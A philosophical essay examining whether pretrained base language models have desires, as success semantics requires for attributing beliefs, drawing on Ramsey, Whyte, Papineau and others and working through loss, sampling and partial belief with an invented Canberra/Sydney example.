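# Whether pretrained language models have desires that success semantics can pair with beliefs

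## What is being asked, and of what kind of system

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about what gives a belief its content, such as what makes a belief the belief that it is raining. According to the theory, a belief's content is the condition under which actions based on it would fulfil the agent's desires. A language model trained only to predict text produces many sentences that look like statements of belief, but it has no obvious desires. Whether it has beliefs, on this theory, therefore depends first on whether anything about it counts as a desire.

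Success semantics grew out of an example in the philosopher Frank Ramsey's half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with Moore. A chicken has had unpleasant experiences with a certain sort of caterpillar and now leaves such caterpillars alone. Saying that the chicken believes they are poisonous can mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. The behaviour is tied to poison, rather than to the caterpillars' colour or the weather, because avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous, and otherwise the chicken just misses a meal. Ramsey generalised the point to any actions that are useful exactly when some proposition p holds. Such actions might count as a belief that p, and the belief is true when the actions are useful.

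Ramsey did not spell out what "useful" meant, and the example works because every reader fills in the same answer: the chicken wants food and does not want to be ill. Change the wants and the belief changes too, though the bird moves exactly as before. For a chicken that wanted to be ill, leaving a caterpillar alone would be useful only if the caterpillar was harmless, so the same abstention would amount to a belief that it was harmless. A chicken with no wants at all would have nothing for its behaviour to be useful for. (One could take "useful" to mean good for the chicken's survival, whatever the chicken happens to want. The standard then comes from biological function instead of desire, which is a different theory.)

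Ramsey put the chicken aside almost at once, preferring to discuss beliefs that people express in words. He took these to consist of words, spoken or imagined, together with a feeling of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) likewise treats the beliefs of animals without language as dispositions to act, and those of language users as mental states that involve words. This makes it a little awkward to apply the chicken's case to a language model, which produces only words. But Ramsey's account of beliefs expressed in words also involves wants. A few pages on, he asked why anyone should want to have a feeling of belief towards some words when what they describe is the case, and answered that the effects of the feeling are then "more often satisfactory". Effects have to be satisfactory to somebody, just as actions have to be useful to somebody.

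### The belief principle and the desire principle

The step from a chicken to a general theory came much later. As Nanay recounts in *Success semantics* (2012), the philosopher J. T. Whyte extended Ramsey's idea in 1990 to beliefs of every kind, and put the fulfilment of desires where Ramsey had put usefulness. The theory in this form rests on two principles:

- The belief principle: a state is a belief that P if it has a disposition to combine with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if P.
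- The desire principle: a state is a desire for an outcome O if it has a disposition to combine with the agent's beliefs to cause behaviour that would bring about O if those beliefs were true.

A woman looks out of the window and picks up an umbrella. Some state of her brain has combined with her desire to stay dry to make her take it, and taking it will keep her dry if it is raining. If she had wanted to keep the washing on the line dry, the same state would have made her bring it in. If she had wanted the garden watered, it would have made her leave the watering can where it was. Each of these actions gets her what she wants if it is raining, so the state is a belief that it is raining. Similarly, her desire is a desire to stay dry because the actions it causes keep her dry if her beliefs are true. It makes her take the umbrella if she believes it is raining, and take the covered walkway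 to the station if she believes there is one.

Each principle mentions the other state because nobody acts on a belief or a desire alone. Someone who believes it is raining may take an umbrella if they want to stay dry, or leave it at home if they want to get wet. So an observer can infer a belief from behaviour only by already knowing the desire behind it, and a desire only by already knowing the belief. To avoid this circularity, Whyte proposed a class of basic desires, whose fulfilment conditions can be stated without first knowing what the agent believes.

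Like Whyte, Robert Stalnaker pairs belief with desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether artificial systems can have mental states and welfare, quotes his 1984 definition. Stalnaker defines believing that P as being disposed to act in ways that would generally satisfy one's desires, "whatever they are", if P and one's other beliefs were true. This definition requires a believer to have desires without restricting what they are for.

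Stalnaker's clause about "other beliefs" meets an objection that Nanay discusses at length. The success of an action nearly always depends on several beliefs at once. Someone who goes to the kitchen for cookies relies on the cookies being in the cupboard and on the cupboard being in the kitchen, so the success of that trip alone cannot determine the content of either belief. The usual reply is that each belief also contributes to many other actions, combined with different beliefs each time, and that we can work out its content from all of these actions together, as one solves simultaneous equations. The case is harder if the cupboard is locked, because the trip then fails even though both of these beliefs are true. Whyte answered that the agent also believes, falsely, that nothing stands in the way. Nanay finds this answer unsatisfactory on either of two readings. If such a belief is just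 whatever moves people to act, its truth does not guarantee success, because people often act on a mere chance of succeeding. If it is defined as the belief whose truth would guarantee success, the theory becomes empty.

Nanay proposes returning to Ramsey's modest aims and applying success semantics only to the simple states that directly guide action. This would be a serious loss for anyone who hoped to use it to explain a belief about, say, the Roman Empire. The restricted theory still relies on actions that succeed or fail, so it still needs desires, or at least something in their place, to settle what counts as success.

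### How a base model produces text

A language model is an artificial neural network: a very large collection of numbers, called weights, with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give an account of it for philosophers that needs little mathematics. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. At each layer an operation called attention updates a token's numbers with information from other tokens in the text, so that the numbers for "it" can come to reflect which noun "it" stands for. What comes out at the end is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far:

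P(next token | all the tokens before it)

After "To be or not to", for example, the model might give its highest probability to "be".

Ordinary code outside the network then picks one token, usually at random according to the network's probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The longer text goes back in as input, the network computes new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the code reaches a length limit or draws a token that marks the end of the text. Whoever runs the program can change how the draw works without changing the network. For example, a setting called temperature can shift the odds towards the most likely tokens or make the odds more even.

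The belief principle relies on behaviour, and it is not obvious whether a model's behaviour is the set of probabilities or the token that the code drew from it. This problem did not arise for the chicken. Keeling and Street, as reported by Millière and Buckner, argue against measuring a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, because the count depends partly on the temperature, which the user chose. A belief inferred from the drawn tokens could be wrong for the same reason.

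Training sets the model's weights, and they stay fixed while it generates text. Earlier tokens affect later ones only because they are part of the new input. What a finished base model writes therefore doesn't change it in the way that unpleasant meals changed the chicken.

What training works to reduce is a quantity called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that an existing text runs "She put the keys in her bag", and that the model, given everything up to "her", gave "bag" a probability of 0.25. Then

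loss = −ln(0.25) ≈ 1.386

The loss is zero if the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training repeats the comparison over text that often runs to trillions of words, and adjusts the weights so that the loss falls on average.

Low loss is the most obvious candidate for something that a base model could want, but computing the loss requires an existing text to compare the model's probabilities with. When a trained model generates new text, there is no next token to compare them with until the sampling code draws one, and that code doesn't need to compute a loss.

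### Base models and post-trained models

A model that has had only this training is called a base model or pretrained model. Millière and Buckner describe it as good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions or holding a conversation. Given a question, it may answer it, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. The chatbots that most people use have gone through a further stage called post-training. Developers train the base model on example prompts with suitable responses, then use people's rankings of its outputs to shift it towards responses that are helpful, honest and harmless.

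Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, argue that this difference may decide whether a model has beliefs at all. In their view, a false belief is defective because it is false, whereas imagining something false, such as being head chef at a French restaurant, is not a mistake. Training shapes a base model's internal states only to get the probabilities of the next token right for the training text. A state that represented the world falsely but improved those probabilities would be working as it should. So even if a base model contains a detailed and accurate picture of the world, none of its states has truth as its standard, and none of them is a belief. Human feedback can change this, because raters can reward truthful answers, and truth can then become part of what the model's states are for.

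The argument is a good reason to treat base models separately, but a defender of success semantics need not accept its conclusion. The chicken does not aim at truth either. It wants to eat and not to be ill, and truth matters only because actions based on true beliefs tend to get it what it wants. What a base model lacks is desires. If it had desires of any sort, its states could be true or false in the same derivative way, whatever it was trained for.

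Desires are much harder to find in a base model than in the systems built from it. A post-trained model has been trained on ratings that favoured some kinds of output over others, so one can at least ask whether it has come to want what the raters rewarded. Desires are easier still to find in language agents, programs that build a language model into a larger system for planning and acting. *AI Wellbeing* goes through a range of theories of belief and desire and concludes that almost all of them allow such agents to have both. A base model has no ratings in its history, no planning system around it and no bodily needs such as hunger. If it has desires, they must come from the training on prediction or from the text it is continuing, which is full of characters, the speakers and writers whose words the model produces, with many different desires.

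A system can contain information without having beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though the snow knows nothing about wildlife. Similarly, base models often complete factual sentences correctly, but that does not show that they know, and therefore believe, what those sentences say.

The training objective doesn't settle whether a base model has desires, so we have to study the trained model to find out. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the opposite shortcut, which is to conclude that a base model cannot believe or want anything because it only predicts tokens. Part of their reply is that most models have had further training, which isn't true of a base model. But they also argue that a system's training objective doesn't fully describe what the system does, and this does apply to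 base models. A model trained only on prediction may turn out to be able to translate or solve mathematical problems, though it doesn't follow that it may also turn out to have desires.

### The order of the questions

The answer affects how we should describe a model's errors. Suppose a base model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". A person who sincerely said this would have a false belief about Australia. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the irrational, which falls short of the norms of reason, from the arational, such as a toaster, to which those norms do not apply. If a base model has no beliefs, its "Sydney" is not a mistaken opinion about Australia and needs another explanation, for instance how often "Sydney" and "Australia" occur together in the training text.

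Judging whether a base model has desires requires a standard for what a state must do to count as a desire, and an account of how some desires could have content that does not already depend on beliefs. The candidates in a base model include low loss, a tendency to steer towards text that is easy to predict, and the goals of the characters in the text. The choice among them matters because the belief principle may give the same output a different content for each. If none of them qualifies, either a base model has no beliefs, or success semantics in its usual form is the wrong test for such a model, perhaps because something other than a desire can determine what counts as success.

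## What success semantics requires of a desire

The belief principle and the desire principle let an observer infer a belief from a known desire, or a desire from a known belief. But Whyte also wanted to explain what makes a state a belief about rain, and for that purpose the two principles together are circular.

### One equation with two unknowns

In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) compares the two principles to a single equation with two unknowns. Both express the same thought, that actions based on true beliefs achieve what the agent desires. This ties the contents of beliefs to the contents of desires without determining either.

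Suppose a man opens the left-hand tin on a shelf. The obvious interpretation is that he wants tea and believes that the tin contains tea. This interpretation satisfies the principles, because if the belief is true, opening the tin gets him tea. But an interpretation on which he wants coffee and believes that the tin contains coffee satisfies them equally well, as does one about diamonds. As Papineau points out, an interpretation that satisfies the principles will still do so if we swap what its names and predicates stand for, provided we make the same swap in the beliefs and the desires.

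The two principles mention only what beliefs and desires lead to, so they leave out the fact that the man saw somebody put tea in the tin. That fact may well settle the matter, but it concerns what caused his belief.

The Ramsey-Carnap-Lewis method is a standard philosophical technique for defining several things at once by their relations to one another. One writes down everything a theory claims about the things, replaces their names with variables, and puts "there are things such that" in front. For example, defining a key as what opens a lock and a lock as what a key opens is circular. The method replaces these definitions with one claim: there are two things, x and y, such that turning x inside y draws back a bolt. A key is then whatever plays the role of x, and a lock is whatever plays the role of y. This is no longer circular, because we already know what turning is and what a bolt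 is.

Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics: Motivations, Problems, and Solutions*, considers treating the belief and desire principles in the same way. The result is roughly that there are states x and y such that the x's combine with the y's to cause behaviour, and this behaviour gives the y's a property F if the x's have a property T. T is meant to be truth and F fulfilment, but those are the notions that needed explaining, and nothing else in the sentence fixes what T and F are. The sentence also gives no reason to take the x's as beliefs and the y's as desires rather than the reverse.

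The philosophers Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel think the circularity is harmless as long as we have independent evidence for attributing either the beliefs or the desires. Shojaeenejad objects that this reduces the theory to a rule for attributing mental states, which no longer explains what it is for a state to have content. Even as a rule, it helps only with agents whose desires we can discover in some other way, and it is unclear whether a base model has any desires.

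### Whyte's basic desires

Whyte wanted to say what a basic desire is for without mentioning beliefs. He began from Bertrand Russell's idea that a desire usually goes away when people get what they want. Wittgenstein had objected to the view that a desire is for whatever would make it go away. A hard blow to the stomach takes away a person's appetite, but a hungry person does not want to be hit.

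Whyte's answer was to add reinforcement. Someone who is hungry late at night and finds an open restaurant will probably go back there the next time she is hungry at that hour. Someone who loses her appetite watching a disgusting video will not play it again the next time she wants dinner. Both the meal and the video made the desire go away, but only the meal strengthened the behaviour that led to it. For Whyte, a basic desire is a desire for whatever would both make it go away and strengthen the behaviour that led to that result.

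Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, turns the idea into a definition. An outcome G is what fulfils a desire D if two things hold:

- there is an action A such that D causes A, A causes G, and G makes D disappear;
- the disappearance of D raises the probability that D will cause A in future.

Suppose I go to the fridge because of a craving. If the chocolate I find there ends the craving and makes me more likely to go to the fridge next time, then the craving was for chocolate.

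Whyte's version depends on the reinforcement an outcome would bring if it came about, so even a person's first craving can have an object. Fred Dretske, who also explained desires by reinforcement, relied on what an agent had actually learned. Whyte also considered people who drink a cup of tea and still want tea as much as ever. He thought their desire for the first cup had gone and a desire for another had replaced it.

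Once the contents of the basic desires are fixed, the two principles can fix the contents of other desires and of beliefs. Suppose a woman feels like cherries, goes to a bowl on the kitchen table and eats some.

1. Eating cherries makes her desire go away, and makes her more likely to go to the bowl when the desire returns. So it is a basic desire to eat cherries.
2. Some other state combined with this desire to send her to the table rather than to the fridge. Going to the table fulfils the desire if there are cherries on the table. By the belief principle, this state is a belief that there are cherries on the table.
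3. On another day the same belief combines with a different desire, and she carries the bowl from the table to a guest. If the belief is true, the guest gets cherries. By the desire principle, she has a desire for the guest to have cherries.

The new desire can then help to give content to further beliefs, and so on. Whyte needs this because many desires could never be basic. A man who wants his family to cremate him will be dead when they do it, so he can't then lose the desire or repeat whatever led to the cremation. But the desire may lead him to sign a form because he believes that his family will follow its instructions. If the belief is true, they will cremate him, and this is how the desire gets its object.

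### Unnoticed cherries, imitation cherries and normal conditions

Whyte himself noticed that reinforcing satisfaction and fulfilment can each occur without the other. Suppose the woman wants to possess some cherries, and somebody slips a bag of them into her handbag without her noticing. She now has what she wanted, but because she doesn't know it, the desire may well persist, and nothing she did becomes more likely to be repeated. On another day she buys imitation cherries that taste exactly like real ones. She wanted real ones, perhaps because she thinks they are healthier, but the imitations end the craving, and she goes back to the same stall the next week. If we went by reinforcing satisfaction alone, we would have to say that she wanted either real or imitation cherries.

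Whyte's solution was to consider only what would reinforcingly satisfy the desire under normal conditions, so he had to explain "normal". He proposed that an outcome counts if it would go on reinforcingly satisfying the desire no matter how much the agent's perceptual capacities improved. With sharper senses, the woman would notice the cherries in her handbag. She would also taste the difference between the real and the imitation ones, and she would stop going back to the stall. Whyte couldn't define normal conditions as those in which reinforcing satisfaction and fulfilment coincide, because the account is meant to explain fulfilment. Defining them as usual conditions would also fail, because mistakes can be usual, as they would be if every stall in town sold imitations.

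Shojaeenejad describes a case that this does not cover. Someone wants to eat cherries, and an outside force puts them in her mouth, works her jaws and makes her swallow. Her desire is satisfied, but she did nothing that its satisfaction could make her more likely to do again, and sharper senses would make no difference.

Anandi Hattiangadi objected more generally in 2007 that we can't tell what would count as an improvement in someone's perception without assuming something about what she wants. In that case, the definition of a basic desire relies on the agent's desires after all. A defender of Whyte could define an improvement as any greater ability to tell states of the world apart, whatever the agent wants, but this would include far too much. What the woman would do if she could tell one subatomic particle from another is irrelevant to her liking for cherries. The relevant improvements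 let her tell cherries from imitations, or a full handbag from an empty one, and we pick these out only because we already know that she wants cherries.

Better senses might also change the desire itself. A woman with a much finer palate might come to want only cherries of one exact acidity. Ordinary cherries would then fail to satisfy her, though they are what she wants now. To exclude such changes, we would again have to know what she wants now. Hattiangadi's objection therefore seems essentially right, even if "improvement" can be defined without presupposing what she wants.

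### Starting from sensations

Shojaeenejad proposes a repair that retains reinforcing satisfaction but does without normal conditions. He thinks Whyte started from the wrong desires. Whether someone's desire to possess cherries goes away depends on whether she believes she has some, and this belief can be false. Shojaeenejad instead starts from what he calls immediate desires, which are desires for the agent's own experiences, such as a cherry-like taste. These states, also called "sensory inclinations", include the urges that come with itches, hunger and thirst.

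These desires leave much less room for error, because the experience itself reinforces the behaviour. The agent needn't have any belief about it. An infant or a vole can like a taste and seek it again without forming a thought about what it is tasting. Shojaeenejad gives the example of someone who would bet money that a certain action won't produce the taste. If the action does produce it, she will still tend to repeat the action, against her own belief.

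Imitation cherries are no longer a problem, since they do provide the taste. A woman who thinks she wants only real cherries may find that imitations end her craving just as well, and conclude that part of what she wanted was the taste. If somebody stimulated her brain so that she tasted cherries without doing anything, there would again be no behaviour to reinforce. Shojaeenejad replies that the taste would still have a tendency to reinforce behaviour. If she had pressed a button to produce the taste, she would be inclined to press it again.

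The beliefs that come directly from such desires are similarly modest. At first, the woman believes only that what is in the bowl will taste of cherries. This belief would be false if the bowl contained painted stones, but it doesn't distinguish cherries from perfect imitations, because both would give her the taste. If a scientist removed her brain and connected it to a computer that supplied the same tastes in response to the same attempted movements, the program, rather than any fruit, would make her simplest beliefs true or false.

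Whether a system without sensations can have desires and beliefs depends on how strictly we take the repair. If the most basic desires must be desires for experiences, a system that feels nothing has no desires to start from, and therefore no beliefs, however sensible its behaviour looks. But the argument for the repair relies only on an internal state that reinforces behaviour whether or not the agent has a belief about it, and such a state need not be felt.

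Imagine a robot that learns its way around a house. When its battery is low, a signal makes it search for the charger. The rising charge switches the signal off and strengthens whatever route the robot took. The charge thus reinforcingly satisfies the signal, as the taste does the craving, though few people would suppose that the robot feels hungry. (Someone might deny that the signal is a desire, but that would be an objection to explaining desires by reinforcing satisfaction, with or without sensations.)

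Success changes what the robot will do next time, but it doesn't change a finished base model in this way. The model's weights stay fixed while it generates text, so nothing that results from the text can strengthen the dispositions stored in them. Even though Whyte asks only what an outcome *would* reinforce, an ideal outcome would still leave the weights unchanged. Earlier tokens do affect later ones within a text, and this might resemble reinforcement, but any such effect would end with the text. The lasting changes happen in training, so anyone applying Whyte's account to a base model would have to start there.

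### From the first desires to the rest

Even with a secure starting point, the theory still has to get from basic desires to beliefs, and from those beliefs to the remaining desires. Chandler argues that it can't. In Whyte's formulation, the truth condition of a belief is what would be enough to fulfil *any* desire with which the belief could combine to cause action. Suppose we know the object of only one desire, the woman's desire to eat cherries, and want to find the content of her belief about the table. If the belief also combines with other desires, such as the one that makes her serve the guest, we can't work out its content without knowing what would fulfil those too, and we don't yet know that. If it combines with no other desires, we can work out its content, but there is no other desire whose object it could help us find.

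One way to escape this is to drop the word "any". Shojaeenejad arranges beliefs and desires in levels. Beliefs on the lowest level get their content only from how they combine with immediate desires. These beliefs give content to a further set of desires, which give content to further beliefs, and so on. We never need to know the objects of all the desires at once.

This answers Chandler's argument as he states it, but loses some precision. Whyte had reason to consider every desire, because additional desires can distinguish contents that one desire alone does not. Someone who only wants the taste of cherries will go to the bowl whether it holds cherries or imitations, whereas someone who also wants to plant a cherry tree needs it to hold real cherries. On the levelled account, this difference can enter only at a higher level, through a desire whose own content comes from the vaguer beliefs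 below it. How that works in detail still needs explaining.

Chandler also doubts the desire principle itself. If a person's beliefs are true, her action will bring about what she wants, but often many other things too. When the woman walks to the table for cherries, she also wears out the kitchen floor. We can exclude some of these side effects by counting only the effects shared by all the actions that come from the same desire. A desire for cherries might equally send the woman to a market or up a tree, and neither would wear out the floor. But some side effects accompany every action. Almost everything a base model does makes a text longer, and this isn't enough to show that it wants longer texts.

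Robert Brandom objected to the step from desires to beliefs. Whyte claimed that true beliefs guarantee success, and Brandom replied in 1994 that an action can fail because of ignorance even when every belief behind it is true. For example, I might go home to work on my laptop, correctly believing that I own one and that it is in my room, but fail because an electrical fault I have no beliefs about has ruined it.

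Whyte's general reply is that agents also believe nothing stands in their way, but this faces the difficulties Nanay raised about the locked cupboard. In 1997 Whyte proposed a more specific version, on which anyone who acts must believe that, if certain things are so and she does this particular thing, she will get what she wants. In the laptop case that belief is false, so the failure is due to a false belief. Dokic and Engel support him with an example from perception. A door looks as if it will open, and our surprise when it doesn't suggests that we had taken it to be openable. Shojaeenejad is doubtful, because although a door may look openable, a shop down the road doesn't look as if walking there will get you bread. People also seem able to act as long as they don't believe they will fail.

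Shojaeenejad prefers to give up the guarantee of success. Nanay had proposed that the simple states which directly guide action need only make success more probable, whatever else is going on in the agent's mind, and Shojaeenejad extends this to sets of ordinary beliefs. A single belief's content is then what the contents of all possible sets containing it have in common. If there are cherries on the table, going there makes the woman more likely to eat some, even if the kitchen door turns out to be stuck. This may be too generous, because many things that are not part of what she believes also make success more probable, such as her good health. But some weakening of this kind seems necessary for a language model if its behaviour includes drawing tokens at random, since hardly any state of the network could guarantee the result of the draw.

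### Papineau's alternative

Papineau accepts the belief principle and agrees that it needs an independent account of desires, but he takes that account from biology. In his view, a desire is for the effect that it has the biological purpose of producing, meaning the effect for which past selection favoured it. This selection can occur through evolution or through learning within a single lifetime. He explains desires before beliefs because beliefs have no results of their own for selection to favour. Selection can favour them only for helping to bring about whatever the agent desires.

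Papineau has several objections to explaining desires by satisfaction or reinforcement. Eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, and in cases of sour grapes people stop wanting something because they can't get it. Whyte could treat the peanuts like the second cup of tea, and point out that failing to reach the grapes doesn't encourage anyone to try again. Papineau's objection to reinforcement is harder to answer. He writes that he has often bought chocolate at the corner shop and still has no desire to visit the shop as an end in itself. Creatures that can deliberate don't need success to automatically strengthen their desire for the means.

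Whyte requires only that visits to the shop become more likely when the desire for chocolate returns, and presumably they do. But this may be because Papineau has come to believe that the shop sells chocolate. The change in behaviour would then depend on a belief, and basic desires were meant to provide a starting point that didn't depend on beliefs.

The two accounts also differ over whether the past matters. Suppose an exact duplicate of the woman came into being by chance. On Papineau's account, the duplicate would have no desires, because no process of selection has shaped it. On Whyte's, it could want cherries immediately, because what matters is the effect that eating them would have on it now. A finished base model is in roughly the opposite position, because it has been through a lot of training but is no longer being trained. It could therefore have purposes on Papineau's account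 even if, on Whyte's, it has nothing that an outcome would still reinforce.

### A checklist for candidates

Something in or around a base model can serve as a starting point for success semantics only if it meets the following requirements:

- It is a state of the system itself. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor, but this desire belongs to the owner and can't determine what the robot believes.
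- It combines with other states of the system to cause behaviour, so that different beliefs would lead it to cause different actions. A pupil that narrows in bright light doesn't meet this requirement, because it narrows whatever its owner believes.
- We can say what would fulfil it without first assuming what the system believes.

Whyte, Shojaeenejad and Papineau all accept these requirements for the desires they start from. Whyte adds that fulfilment must make the desire go away and reinforce the behaviour that led to it, and that this must remain true however much the agent's perception improves. Shojaeenejad keeps the requirement about reinforcement, drops the one about perception, and starts from desires for experiences. Papineau needs none of this, but he does require a history of selection.

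Only the starting desires need fulfilment conditions that we can state without assuming what the agent believes. The woman's desire for a guest to have cherries can get its object from her beliefs, once other desires have given those beliefs their content. If we can't say what would fulfil a base model's state without assuming what the model believes, the state may still be a desire, but only if the model has other desires too.

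## How the assumed desire changes the belief read from an output

If some desire in a base model meets these requirements, an observer can use the belief principle to infer the model's beliefs from its output, but the result depends on which desire the observer assumes. For example, a model might give the following probabilities. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity each city's name counts as one token.

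- After "The capital of Australia is" (the plain prompt), it gives Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.35 and everything else together 0.05.
- After "Tourists often wrongly say that the capital of Australia is" (the tourist prompt), it gives Sydney 0.85.

The model might want low loss, or to state the truth, or to speak as the imagined writer of the text would.

### What the model believes under each desire

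If the model wants low loss, it wants its probabilities to fit the next token in some existing text. Whether they fit depends on that text, so its beliefs are about the text. It is 60% confident that the next word after the plain prompt is "Canberra", and 85% confident that the next word after the tourist prompt is "Sydney". These beliefs don't conflict because they are about different texts.

This reading takes the model's probabilities as its degrees of belief, which is fair only if an agent with this desire does best by reporting what it actually believes. It does. The log score of a report is just the loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. If the model's degrees of belief are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and it reports exactly these, its expected log score is

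0.60 ln 0.60 + 0.35 ln 0.35 + 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ −0.824

If it reports 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 instead, its expected score is

0.60 ln 0.90 + 0.35 ln 0.08 + 0.05 ln 0.02 ≈ −1.143

Every other report also does worse than the honest one. Scoring rules with this property are called "strictly proper". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how paying people by such rules gives them a reason to reveal their real degrees of belief.

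The result depends on the logarithm. Suppose the model wanted the probability of the actual token, rather than its logarithm, to be as high as possible. That probability would average 0.60² + 0.35² + 0.05² = 0.485 if the model reported its beliefs honestly, but 0.60 if it gave Canberra a probability of 1. A model with this desire would spread its probability over all three outcomes only if it thought them equally likely. An observer who assumed this desire would therefore have to read 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 as a belief that each outcome had a one in three chance.

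If we assume that the model desires to state the truth, we can attribute beliefs about Australia to it. In a crude version, the model wants to name the real capital whenever the next word is a city, and we treat its most probable token as its answer. After the plain prompt, "Canberra" fulfils this desire if Canberra is the capital, so the model believes that it is. After the tourist prompt, "Sydney" fulfils the desire only if Sydney is the capital, so we would have to say that mentioning tourists changed the model's belief about the capital.

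A fairer assumption is that the model wants the whole sentence to be true. "Tourists often wrongly say that the capital of Australia is Sydney" can be true only if the capital is not Sydney, which fits a belief that it is Canberra. But the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.35 after the plain prompt, as well as 0.85 after the prompt about tourists. If the sampling code draws one token after each prompt, it will draw Sydney both times in about 30% of cases (0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 0.30). The two resulting sentences can't both be true, so no consistent set of beliefs would make both outputs succeed.

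The conflict disappears if the model wants to speak as the imagined writer would. It would then believe that the writer of the plain sentence would probably write "Canberra" but might well write "Sydney", and that a writer complaining about tourists would write "Sydney". These beliefs resemble the ones it would have if it wanted low loss, but they are about a writer rather than the text. If a printer had turned "Canberra" into "Canada", a confident belief that "Canberra" came next in the text would be false, but the belief that the writer would write "Canberra" could still be true.

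### Whether the action is the distribution or the drawn token

The belief we read from an output also depends on whether we count the whole distribution or the token that the code draws from it as the model's action. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes a model's behaviour as generating sequences of tokens. In 2024, the same two philosophers wrote that language models simply output probability distributions over tokens.

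If we assume the model desires low loss, the output to interpret is its probability distribution, because the loss depends on the probabilities and not on which token is drawn. A desire to state the truth requires us to interpret the drawn token instead, because a distribution over cities is not a statement and so can't be true or false.

If the action is the drawn token, the same state of the network leads to "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on the next. An observer who assumes the truth desire and takes each draw separately would have to say that the model's belief about Australia had changed, though only the random number was different. Since the belief principle is about dispositions, the observer could instead count how often each token comes up. But these frequencies depend on the temperature, so Keeling and Street's objection to counting answers applies. Halving the temperature squares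 the odds between tokens. If we treat "everything else" as one token, Canberra then comes up 74% of the time and Sydney 25%, so the user would have made the model more confident about Australia without changing the network.

If a system answers "Canberra" 60% of the time, an observer can read that as 60% confidence only by assuming that the system chooses its answers in proportion to its confidence. A desire for truth doesn't imply this, because someone who wants to state the truth and is 60% confident that the answer is Canberra should say "Canberra" every time, not six times in ten.

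The distribution is probably the better choice because it is the last thing the network itself computes. But anyone who chooses it can no longer treat stating the truth as something the model does in one step.

### The difficulty with partial belief

A probability of 0.60 raises a problem that success semantics already had with people. The belief principle works well only when the agent is certain. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (Tang 2014) gives the example of Ida, who believes a proposition p to degree 0.5. She wants money, so she accepts a bet that pays $500 if p is false and costs her nothing otherwise. Her action fulfils her desire if p is false, although she acts on a partial belief that p.

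The base model also hedges. Suppose it wants low loss and assigns 0.60 to "Canberra", 0.35 to "Sydney" and the remaining 0.05 elsewhere. If "Canberra" comes next, its loss is 0.51, but assigning "Canberra" 0.90 would have cut this to 0.11. If "Sydney" comes next, its loss is 1.05, and more probability on "Sydney" would have lowered it. The same is true of any other token. So no state of affairs makes the model's actual output the one that best fulfils its desire, and the belief behind that output therefore has no obvious truth condition.

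Whyte replied in 1990 that success semantics applies directly only to full beliefs, meaning certainties. The content of a partial belief is whatever would make the actions it caused succeed "if it were a full belief". If Ida were certain that p, she would act in ways that succeed if p, so p is the content of her partial belief as well. Papineau, Dokic and Engel accept this reply.

In *Intentionality and Partial Belief*, Tang raises two objections to Whyte's asking what would happen if a partial belief were a full one. The first is that a state of believing something to degree 0.7 couldn't have been a state of certainty, so the question makes no sense. This may be too strict, since Whyte could ask about a different state that resembles the first. But then he has to say which state, and Tang's second objection is that he can't do so without already knowing what the partial belief is about.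 Presumably Whyte means us to imagine a full belief *with the same content*, which is what he was trying to explain.

The second objection applies clearly to the Australia example. We could make the model's output certain by raising the probability of either Canberra or Sydney to 1, and the original state doesn't favour either change. A defender could say that the model has several partial beliefs, one for each possible next token, and that each becomes certain in its own way. But we can't separate the beliefs like this without knowing which one is about which token.

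Tang also considers repairing related theories of content by matching degrees of belief with objective probabilities, so that a belief of degree 0.60 would be correct when the objective chance was 0.60. His counterexample is a coin that has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. A sensible person believes to degree 0.5 that it will land heads, but the real chance is 0 or 1. The next token of an existing text also has a chance of 0 or 1, because somebody has already written it.

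The recent literature offers little help with degrees of belief. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas 2018) treats a belief's content as a proposition and leaves aside beliefs that are probability distributions. Nanay's weaker requirement, that success need only become more probable, doesn't explain how a belief of degree 0.60 differs from one of degree 0.90.

### Ramsey's method of measuring both together

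Ramsey himself had a theory of partial belief, which he set out in "Truth and Probability" (1926). It measures degrees of belief and strengths of desire together, from an agent's choices. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reconstructs the method as an answer to what people often call the problem of "the simultaneous determination of belief and desire". Ramsey assumed that the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. For a gamble that gives X if P is true and Y if it is false,

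value of the gamble = value of X × belief in P + value of Y × (1 − belief in P)

The method runs roughly as follows for a woman who would rather have a bicycle than a pen.

1. Offer her a choice between two gambles on a coin toss whose result doesn't otherwise matter to her. One gives her the bicycle for heads and the pen for tails, and the other does the reverse. If she doesn't mind which she gets, she must believe to degree 0.5 that the coin will land heads.
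2. Use the coin to measure her desires. Set the bicycle's value at 1 and the pen's at 0. If she is indifferent between a watch and a coin toss for the bicycle or the pen, the watch is worth 0.5. If she is indifferent between a radio and a coin toss for the bicycle or the watch, the radio is worth 0.75.
3. Use these values to measure her other beliefs. Suppose she is indifferent between the radio and a gamble that gives her the bicycle if Canberra is Australia's capital and the pen if not. Her degree of belief that Canberra is the capital is then (0.75 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.75.

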